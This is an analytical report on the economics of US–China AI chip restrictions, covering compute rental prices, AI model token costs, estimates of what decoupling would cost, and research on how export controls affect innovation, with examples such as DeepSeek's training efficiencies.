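Rents are a better guide to the price of compute than black-market server prices, because they come from a larger and mostly legal market. 中财网's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026), which summarises an unnamed broker's research, reports that the monthly rent for an H100 server around Beijing rose from 65,000 yuan in June to 96,000 yuan in November. For a server with eight chips, that is an increase from about $1.65 to $2.40 per chip-hour.

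The same chip cost more to rent abroad. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 an hour for actual rentals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. Chinese rents were therefore about 12 per cent below the price of actual rentals abroad. In the summer the difference was about 30 per cent, judging by a price of $2.40 for one-year contracts abroad in 中财网's *算力租赁量价齐升 估值重估窗口已开启* (2026).

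The two-region model, which assumes that customers cannot rent compute abroad, would predict higher rental prices in China. Chinese companies could legally rent from data centres in Malaysia or Singapore, however, so a Beijing provider that charged much more than the foreign price would have lost them as customers. Chinese prices may have been even lower than foreign ones because electricity is cheap, because Nvidia does not support smuggled machines, or because the Beijing figures come from longer contracts.

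B300 rents fit this explanation. Particle.news' *China B300 AI Server Prices Hit $1 Million After Smuggling Crackdown* reports that Chinese technology companies were paying up to 190,000 yuan a month in the spring, presumably for a server. That is about $4.65 per chip-hour, close to the $4.55 that a B300 cost to rent abroad in November 2025, even though buying the server cost nearly twice as much in China as abroad.

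Someone who pays $3 million for a server today would have to charge a much higher rent, $10.70 per chip-hour, to recover the money in four years, even if every chip were always in use and electricity were free. An American owner would need less than $2. Buyers paying $3 million are probably not planning to compete for ordinary rental customers. They may need the chips for themselves, or expect Chinese rents to rise sharply once the foreign route closes.

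### After the remote access rule

The first price changes after the rule were in the directions the model predicts. According to 方, B300 rents in China rose by almost 10 per cent between mid-November and early December. Outside China, they fell 7 per cent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to the start-up Liquid Compute. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Ronit Jain, as saying that Asian data centres with Chinese customers had spare capacity and were offering it to Americans.

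Part of that fall may have come before the rule, but another index gives more reason to link them. *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in the week to 28 November, rents fell for the B300 but rose for the B200, H100 and H200. Weaker demand for AI would have lowered all four. Asian operators were trying to place the B300 with new customers, so extra supply is the likelier cause. This index's B300 price, $10.85 an hour, is about 50% higher than Liquid Compute's, so comparisons make sense only within a single index.

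A fall of 6 or 7 per cent is also roughly what one would expect from the amount of computing power involved. On the Institute for Progress's low estimate, the chips that Chinese companies rented abroad in 2026 were roughly 5 per cent of the computing power sold worldwide since 2022. If each 1 per cent fall in rents increases use by about 1 per cent, rents would have to fall by around 5 per cent for other customers to take up all of these chips. The higher estimates of Chinese rentals would mean a much larger fall.

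Most of the adjustment is still to come, because operators have until 17 February 2027 to get licences. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) describes chip sellers who already refuse to supply specialised AI cloud companies if any of their capacity goes to Chinese customers, although the rule allows small rentals. If this practice spreads, rents for Chinese customers will rise more than they would under the rule alone.

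### Restrictions, memory and the investment boom

Compute rents outside China rose steeply in 2026, even though restrictions on Chinese customers should make compute cheaper for everyone else. Even after the November dip, a B300 cost 58 per cent more than a year earlier. H200 rents rose 143 per cent between January and October and B200 rents rose 111 per cent, according to figures from the investment company a16z published in 快科技's *英伟达H200租赁价暴涨143%* (2026). Nvidia told investors in November that some customers were renewing contracts for its older Hopper chips at up to twice the previous price (张, 2026, *英伟达GPU租赁价格上涨，摩尔、寒武纪、壁仞等国产算力股走强*).

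Growing demand explains these increases better than trade restrictions do. The cloud company Nebius, for example, raised its prices by an average of 20 per cent from 1 October (中金在线, *GPU租赁价格再上调！算力供需缺口持续扩大 融资客提前埋伏这8股*, 2026), more than six weeks before the rule. New B300 orders now take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, so even operators with spare chips in Malaysia should find customers eventually.

B200 rents have risen less on longer contracts, which suggests that customers expect the shortage to ease. Between May and November, rents rose 28 per cent for immediate use, 22 per cent on one-year contracts and 14 per cent on two-year contracts, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*.

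Higher memory prices have made accelerators somewhat more expensive everywhere. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which costs about $4,300 at an assumed $15 a gigabyte. Doubling the HBM price would therefore add roughly a tenth to the price of a $40,000 chip, too little to produce a fivefold price difference between Shenzhen and the United States.

A rough calculation can separate the boom's effect on prices from that of the restrictions. The price of a B300 server in China rose from about $500,000 in late 2025 to $3 million a year later. If the boom and the memory shortage had raised it by 58 per cent, as much as foreign rents rose, it would have reached about $800,000. The remaining increase, a little under fourfold, must come from restrictions by both governments, from demand that grew faster in China than abroad, or from unrealistic asking prices. The comparison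 is imperfect because it sets server prices against rents, but no plausible correction would eliminate the remaining increase.

### Why cheap AI services can run on expensive chips

AI developers usually charge by the token. The computing cost of a million tokens is

cost = hourly rent ÷ millions of tokens produced per hour

A chip that rents for $7.20 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens a second makes 3.6 million tokens an hour, at a cost of $2 per million. A more efficient model that doubles the chip's output cuts that cost to $1. A Chinese developer with such a model can therefore pay twice as much for compute as an American developer without one and still have the same cost per token.

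AI service prices also cover research, salaries and profit, so they follow chip rents only loosely. In one week of October, B200 rents rose 13.6 per cent, but the average price of the tokens customers used rose 2.3 per cent, according to 中财网's *AI算力租价大涨13.6% 硬件需求加速兑现* (2026).

Chinese AI services remain much cheaper than foreign ones. The broker's research that gave the Beijing rents puts the average price of Chinese services in late 2026 at 13.46 yuan (about $2) per million tokens, less than an eighth of the foreign average. The comparison may be skewed because the broker was recommending Chinese computing companies and because an average depends heavily on which models customers choose.

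Developers' price lists from the end of 2025 allow a closer comparison, though all these companies have since released newer models. The last column shows the monthly bill for a business that sends a model 1 billion tokens and receives 200 million.

| Model (December 2025) | Price per million tokens sent | Price per million tokens received | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | $0.28 | $0.42 | $364 |
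| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | $0.60 | $2.50 | $1,100 |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | $1.25 | $10 | $3,250 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | $2 | $12 | $4,400 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | $5 | $25 | $10,000 |

The American models were generally stronger, and a better model may need fewer tokens or fewer attempts, so for difficult work the real difference is smaller than the difference between the bills. The Chinese models use only a small share of their parameters for each token, which saves computation. Their developers also publish the parameters, so any cloud company can offer the same model, and competition keeps profit margins low. American developers can charge more as long as customers cannot get equal quality elsewhere.

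### The cost of losing a new Chinese model

The October 2026 draft would, in most cases, let developers publish their models and run them on servers abroad. If Beijing instead blocked both for a developer's next model, businesses could still call the model on servers in China at the same price. But a hospital or bank that must keep its data in its own country would have to use an older Chinese model or a non-Chinese one.

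If a share *s* of the work moves to a model that costs *r* times as much, the bill grows by a factor of

1 + (*r* − 1) × *s*

A business that processes 1.2 billion tokens a month at the average Chinese price pays about $2,400. It might keep simple tasks on a published model and move the hardest fifth of its work to an American one.

| Price of the replacement | A fifth of the work moves | All the work moves |
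|---|---|---|
| 3 times as much | $3,360 | $7,200 |
| 8 times as much | $5,760 | $19,200 |

The lower ratio is between GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking in the earlier table, and the higher one comes from the late-2026 averages. The lower ratio is more realistic for a careful buyer, because American companies also sell cheaper models. The bill would probably start near $3,400 and rise as the published Chinese model became outdated and the business moved more of its work.

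Other customers could also pay more because American developers would have less competition. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a July Reuters report in The Straits Times, predicted higher costs for many businesses if China limited access, but said the limits might apply only to future models.

### Estimates for the whole economy

Researchers have made much larger estimates of what separation would cost. They differ mainly in how complete a separation they assume.

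| Study | Assumption | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association (2021) | Every major region makes all the chips it uses | At least $1 trillion in investment; chip prices 35–65% higher |
| International Monetary Fund (2021) | Technology blocs cut high-tech trade and share less knowledge | Around 5% of GDP for many economies |
| International Monetary Fund (2023) | Trade splits into blocs, mildly or severely | 0.2% to almost 7% of world GDP; 8–12% in some countries if technology also splits |
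| Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (2025) | American chip companies lose all sales to China | About $77 billion in sales in the first year |

The most quoted figure comes from the first study, *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era*, which describes a more extreme situation than a split between the United States and China. Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would each need a complete chip industry large enough to meet their 2019 demand. In a two-way split, China would have to replace TSMC, ASML and SK Hynix, but American companies would keep all three as suppliers, so their costs would rise much less.

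The percentage also applies poorly to AI accelerators because it covers every kind of chip, including legacy chips with low profit margins. Nvidia keeps about three-quarters of its revenue after production costs, so a $40,000 accelerator costs it roughly $10,000 to make. If production became 50 per cent more expensive and Nvidia passed on the whole increase, the price would rise by $5,000, or an eighth.

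The IMF's 2021 study, *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling*, found larger losses than a study of trade alone would, because it also counted the slower spread of ideas between countries and the movement of workers and capital to less productive uses. In the IMF's 2023 estimates, losses in the most severe case are about 35 times those in the mildest.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that generally opposes broad export controls, counted lost sales, which are not the same as a loss to the economy. In 2026 Nvidia could find other buyers for nearly every accelerator it did not sell to China. Its customers in other countries gained, as they do in the two-region model. The lost sales would become an economic loss only if demand weakened.

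## Effects on innovation

Restrictions on chips and AI technology can slow innovation by shrinking research budgets and stopping the exchange of ideas. They can also encourage it, because companies that lose a supplier will pay to develop a substitute. If the industry splits, each side will repeat much of the other's work, though they may arrive at different designs. Economists have measured some of these effects for American export controls, but China's restrictions on AI chips and models are too new for comparable studies.

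### Lost sales and research budgets

American companies lose business when their government restricts a Chinese customer. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) compares American suppliers of Chinese companies on US export control lists with similar American exporters that had no listed customers. In the 20 days after a listing, the suppliers' shares did 2.5 per cent worse than expected. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all 156 together lost about $130 billion.

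Relative to similar companies, the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 per cent and their employment by 6.6 per cent, and they did not find replacement customers within three years. They also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared those customers would resell the goods. But their investment in buildings and equipment did not fall significantly, and Crosignani and colleagues did not test whether research spending changed.

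In *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, examined research spending at 30 large chip companies from the United States and allied countries. Companies affected by the October 2022 controls spent 68 per cent more on research in the following two years than in the two years before, while unaffected companies spent 27 per cent more. This doesn't show that the controls were harmless, because they applied to companies selling chips and tools for AI data centres, which also gained most from the AI boom. Without the controls, their research budgets might have grown even faster.

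By industry estimates, American chipmakers would make large cuts to research if they lost the Chinese market completely. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) calculates that they would spend about $14 billion less on research in the first year, a quarter of their 2024 total of $56.2 billion. An older estimate, in a factsheet from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, was at least $12 billion a year. In 2020 the Boston Consulting Group forecast that a complete ban on sales to China would cost American chip companies 37 per cent of their revenue and force severe research cuts.

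All three organisations have ties to companies that want to sell to China. The Chamber's members are businesses, and BCG wrote its 2021 study of chip supply chains with the American chip industry's trade association. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists donors who gave more than $10,000 in a year, including Nvidia, Intel and Infineon. It also lists Anthropic, which favours strict chip controls, so the donors do not all want the same policy.

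ITIF's result depends almost entirely on the assumption that American chip companies would cut research spending in proportion to lost sales. ITIF multiplies $77 billion of lost sales by 17.7 per cent, the share of revenue that these companies spent on research in 2024. It calls this conservative because it expects the share to fall too when revenue falls.

Nvidia's accounts suggest that research spending follows revenue more loosely. In the year to January 2023 the company spent $7.3 billion on research, or 27 per cent of its revenue. Two years later its revenue was almost five times as high, but its research spending had risen only to $12.9 billion, or 10 per cent. If the whole industry's research budget responded as weakly to a fall in revenue, the lost sales estimated by ITIF would reduce it by about $5 billion. Nvidia's spending during a boom is a poor guide to how the industry would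 respond to a slump, but the calculation shows how much the estimated cut depends on the assumed link between revenue and research spending.

Analysts also disagree about whether the size of American budgets is the right measure. In CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a debate with Marco Macchiavelli, who worked on the study of American suppliers, the opposing contributor accepts that controls reduce profits but argues that a company's position relative to its competitors matters more. On this view, an American chipmaker can lose some sales and still benefit if the controls hold its Chinese competitors back further. Whether the controls do so depends on how Chinese companies respond.

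### Scarcity and protected demand

A US rule from 2007 provides unusually good evidence on that response. Officials proposed restricting 77 categories of exports to China that had military uses, but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) compared Chinese companies that had imported the restricted products with those that had imported only products from the dropped categories.

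The first group's imports of the restricted products from the United States fell by almost 90 per cent. Its research spending rose by 49 per cent and its patent applications by 41 per cent. Both increases lasted, and state-owned companies contributed little to them. Among Chinese suppliers of the restricted products, patent applications in the affected technologies more than quadrupled, but the chance that a supplier applied for any such patent rose by only 4.4 percentage points. A fairly small number of companies must therefore have filed most of the additional applications.

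The results are less encouraging for Chinese companies that the United States restricts by name. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched such companies from 2015 to 2022 with similar ones that were not named, and found that being named did not increase research spending. Han, Jiang and Mei (2026), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, found that sanctioned companies and their customers innovated less and earned lower profits, but that companies further up the supply chain became more productive and produced more original research.

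These findings are compatible. The 2007 rule took certain products away from companies that could otherwise trade normally, so they had both a reason and the means to innovate. A listing, by contrast, can cut a company off from most American technology and damage its whole business. The gains among suppliers appear in both settings because a Chinese maker of etching machines or memory gains customers who can no longer buy from its foreign competitors.

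China's refusal to buy Nvidia's chips creates the same kind of protected demand for Huawei and Cambricon. It could also make them complacent, since their customers cannot buy elsewhere. No study has separated these two effects for AI chips. The 2007 evidence may overstate the benefit to innovation, because many of the products involved were much easier to copy than AI chips.

Patent counts can mislead, especially in China, where governments have rewarded companies for filing. In *Chinese Sputnik Moments?*, Lerner, Narain and colleagues (2026) studied patents in technologies that the US Department of Defense considers critical. Using four text-based measures of quality, they found that the growth in Chinese patenting had not lowered quality relative to American patents, which makes it harder to dismiss the growth as a product of filing rewards.

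Chinese restrictions can also encourage innovation in other countries. Liu and colleagues cite Alfaro and colleagues (2025), who found that China's 2010 cuts to its rare earth export quotas encouraged new supply elsewhere and more innovation in industries that use a lot of rare earths. The yttrium shortage gives chip equipment makers a similar reason to look for other coatings.

### Efficiency and shortage in Chinese AI

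DeepSeek is the usual example of a company that innovated because it lacked chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) presents DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, which used export-compliant H800s, as evidence that China can innovate under constraint. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report for V3 shows where the savings came from.

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Using every parameter for every token would have taken 18 times as many. DeepSeek also saved time by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers.

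DeepSeek's engineers coped with the H800's slow connections by limiting each token to experts on at most four servers, which reduced traffic between machines. They also reserved 20 of the chip's 132 processing units for communication, so that data could travel while the other units kept calculating. The training run took 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about eight weeks.

Scarcity clearly explains the work on communication, which would have been less useful on an H100, but it explains the other work less well. Google researchers published a large mixture-of-experts language model in 2017, five years before the chip controls. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months since 2012. Developers with plenty of chips also want training to take less computing power, because they can use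 what they save to train a larger model.

Chinese developers have also been able to save money by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, and by renting chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported that after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a US agency began to map how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas. The quality of recent Chinese models therefore shows what developers could do during a partial shortage, but gives little evidence about a complete one.

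Chinese AI developers describe the chip shortage as a handicap. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's report on V3.2, from December 2025, states that the model has less world knowledge than the leading closed models because DeepSeek used less computing power to train it. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then a leader of Alibaba's Qwen team, told a Beijing conference that serving customers took up most of the team's computing resources, while OpenAI could devote far more to research.

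The US remote access rule of November 2026 worsens the shortage. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. According to people familiar with the matter, the company expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad.

A short calculation shows what this implies. Suppose a share *f* of the time between releases depends on computing power and the rest does not, and suppose Moonshot keeps a share *k* of its computing power. The gap between releases then grows by a factor of

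(1 − *f*) + *f* / *k*

A doubling means that Moonshot would lose half of its computing power if all of the work depends on it (*f* = 1), or two-thirds if only half of the work does. Both figures are far above the average loss of about a third that the Institute for Progress forecast for Chinese companies.

The report is plausible, but it relies on unnamed sources and describes the worst case. Moonshot may get some licences, and it can still rent small clusters without a licence. It could also release smaller models on its usual schedule.

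Z.ai has already had to make such a choice. It planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026, but the model was delayed. A source told The Business Times that this was partly because of American developers' defences against distillation, and that the new chip rule could push the release into early 2027 or later. On 23 November Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If so, the shortage has led Z.ai to build a more efficient model while delaying a more powerful one.

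Efficiency gains also give Chinese developers a shorter-lived advantage than chips give their competitors. Suppose a Chinese company has a tenth of an American company's computing power and finds a method that doubles what each chip can do. Its effective computing power rises to a fifth of the American company's, but returns to a tenth if it publishes the method and the American company adopts it. Keeping the method secret would preserve the advantage for longer, which gives Chinese developers a commercial reason to publish less as the chip shortage worsens.

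### Less shared knowledge

VoxChina's *AI Patents in the United States and China* finds that Chinese AI patents rely heavily on American frontier technology, while American patents rely much less on Chinese work. If the two countries stopped exchanging ideas entirely, Chinese AI research would therefore probably suffer more at first.

But this dependence has weakened across Chinese technology as a whole. Han and colleagues measured it by counting how often patents in each country cite patents from the other. China's dependence on American technology peaked around 2009 and then declined, even though the two countries' inventors cited each other increasingly often through 2021, when the data end. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by using language-processing software to link 6.7 million Chinese patents to the scientific papers in which their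 ideas probably originated.

American controls seem to have interrupted the flow of knowledge between China and the United States only in some fields. *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) describes the pattern in patent data as a "small yard, high fence", a phrase American officials used for strict controls on a few technologies. Flows into and out of China mostly fell in different fields, which suggests that different policies affected the two directions.

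The largest estimate of what Americans could lose comes from *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (2026), which models a United States that uses no foreign science. It projects that innovation productivity would fall by 48 per cent across 11 critical technologies, and by more than half in AI. These figures are far too high for a split with China alone, since American inventors would still have science from Europe, Japan and elsewhere. The model also relies on past citations, so it cannot show how researchers would adapt.

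Researchers know things that papers leave out, such as which training methods failed. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, compared with 37 per cent in the United States. If Beijing used its exit bans widely, or Washington restricted visas, American laboratories would lose some of their future recruits. China depends less on movement in the other direction. Lerner and colleagues found that fewer than one in ten Chinese patents in critical technologies had an inventor with American training or experience.

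### What foreigners would lose without Chinese open-weight models

Published models are now one of the main ways Chinese AI research reaches other countries. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models, found that new Chinese open models accounted for about 17 per cent of downloads in the year to August 2025, just ahead of American ones at 15.8 per cent. Downloads are a rough measure, because one person may download a model many times while another may download it once and serve millions of users.

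OpenRouter passes developers' requests to many models, so it can measure how much each is used. In a 2025 study with the investment company a16z, it found that Chinese open-weight models processed about 13 per cent of its tokens on average over a year, and nearly 30 per cent in some weeks. OpenRouter's customers compare prices more than most businesses do, so the share in the whole economy was probably lower. Martin Casado of a16z estimated in 2025 that 20 to 30 per cent of start-ups seeking investment used open models, and that about 80 per cent of those used Chinese ones. By that estimate, 16 to 24 per cent of all start-ups seeking investment used Chinese open models.

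These shares have probably risen since. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) cites a July Axios report that American companies increasingly use Chinese open models because they are cheaper and, since Kimi K3, almost as good as American ones. On the 2025 figures alone, roughly an eighth to a quarter of the work of foreign AI developers and start-ups would be at risk if the strongest Chinese models were no longer open.

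Very little of that would disappear at once. China's October 2026 draft exempts published technology, so foreigners could keep running, studying and modifying every model released before a change of policy. They could also keep using methods from published papers, such as DeepSeek's GRPO, which many researchers outside China now use. GRPO trains a model by comparing several of its own answers to the same question, so it doesn't need a second model to judge them.

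The exemption does not guarantee further open releases. If they stopped, a start-up that changes its model about once a year would notice within a year. Changing suppliers means repeating any specialised training and retesting the product, which might take a small team several weeks. Gradient Flow advises developers to have a backup provider ready and to avoid building products that work with only one family of models.

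If the best Chinese models were closed, researchers would lose access to their parameters, which they could not easily buy. They need a model's parameters to find out how it represents facts or whether a safety measure survives further training, and an API gives them only the model's answers. They could turn to open models from American and European developers such as Google, Nvidia and Mistral, but the results might not apply to the most capable systems.

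Chinese developers would also lose the benefit of outside work on their models. According to Alibaba, outsiders had made more than 170,000 models based on Qwen by September 2025. Alibaba can learn from the successful ones without paying for the experiments.

### Duplicated work and separate software

Han and colleagues provide the best evidence that technological separation wastes effort. In fields where Chinese and American patents cite each other less, Chinese companies file more patents but have lower profits, productivity and market values, a pattern the researchers call "reinventing the wheel". They find no such relation for American companies' innovation. A Stanford University summary of an earlier version of the study, SCCEI's *How Does “Decoupling” Affect Firm Performance and Innovation in China*, adds that American companies' market values also fall, but only half as much.

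Moving work between chips that use different software takes extra programming. Programmers have to rewrite the code that controls the processor directly, replace the library that moves data between chips, and find new ways to divide a model among the chips. They then have to check the results, because small differences in rounding can build up over a long training run and ruin it. They must also make each later improvement twice, once for each type of chip.

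The cost of switching from Nvidia to Ascend hardly depends on how many chips a company has, so it falls most heavily on small users. If the switch takes 20 engineers six months, at $200,000 a year each, it costs $2 million. That would double the chip costs of a company buying 100 Ascends at $20,000 each, but add only 1 per cent for a company buying 10,000. Separate software therefore favours large companies and discourages start-ups and universities from trying unfamiliar hardware.

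Shared tools can reduce the work of supporting different chips. When DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp in September 2025, it published some of the chip-level code in TileLang, a programming language that can produce instructions for different makes of chip, and Huawei supported the model the same day. Common standards also help. DeepSeek said it had chosen V3.1's number format for the next generation of Chinese chips, but the format follows an open industry standard that Nvidia's Blackwell chips also support.

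Duplication has some value if the two sides try different approaches. If two teams each have an independent 30 per cent chance of solving a problem, there is a 51 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. The benefit is much smaller if both teams try the same thing. Huawei appears to be doing some of each. It is copying much of what Nvidia already sells, but because it has poor access to advanced manufacturing, it is also connecting thousands of weaker chips and stacking older processors.

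Wasteful duplication can later prove useful, as it did in China's mobile networks. China licensed its own third-generation standard, TD-SCDMA, in 2009, years after other countries had built networks with established standards. Hardly any foreign operators adopted it, but Chinese companies used what they had learned to develop TD-LTE, which became part of the international fourth-generation standard. TD-LTE was included because Chinese and foreign companies still worked in the same standards bodies. If the chip industry split completely, a better Chinese design might never reach foreign data centres.

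### Which effects researchers have measured

| Effect | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| American suppliers lose sales and market value | Measured |
| American chipmakers cut research | Conjecture; their research spending rose after 2022 |
| Chinese suppliers of restricted products innovate more | Measured for earlier controls, but not for AI chips |
| Sanctioned Chinese companies innovate more | Unlikely; studies find no increase or a decline |
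| Separation makes Chinese research less profitable | Measured as a correlation |
| Chip shortages delay Chinese models | Supported by developers' statements and early reports |
| American innovation suffers without foreign science | Projected from past citations |
| Two supply chains produce better designs | Conjecture |

The measured effects are mostly on companies' sales and patents before the AI boom. Patents become public about 18 months after companies apply for them, so the first ones that follow the November 2026 rule will not appear until 2028. Model release dates will provide evidence sooner. If Moonshot and Z.ai release major models on their usual schedules in 2027 despite losing most of their foreign chips, the case that scarcity drives efficiency will be much stronger.
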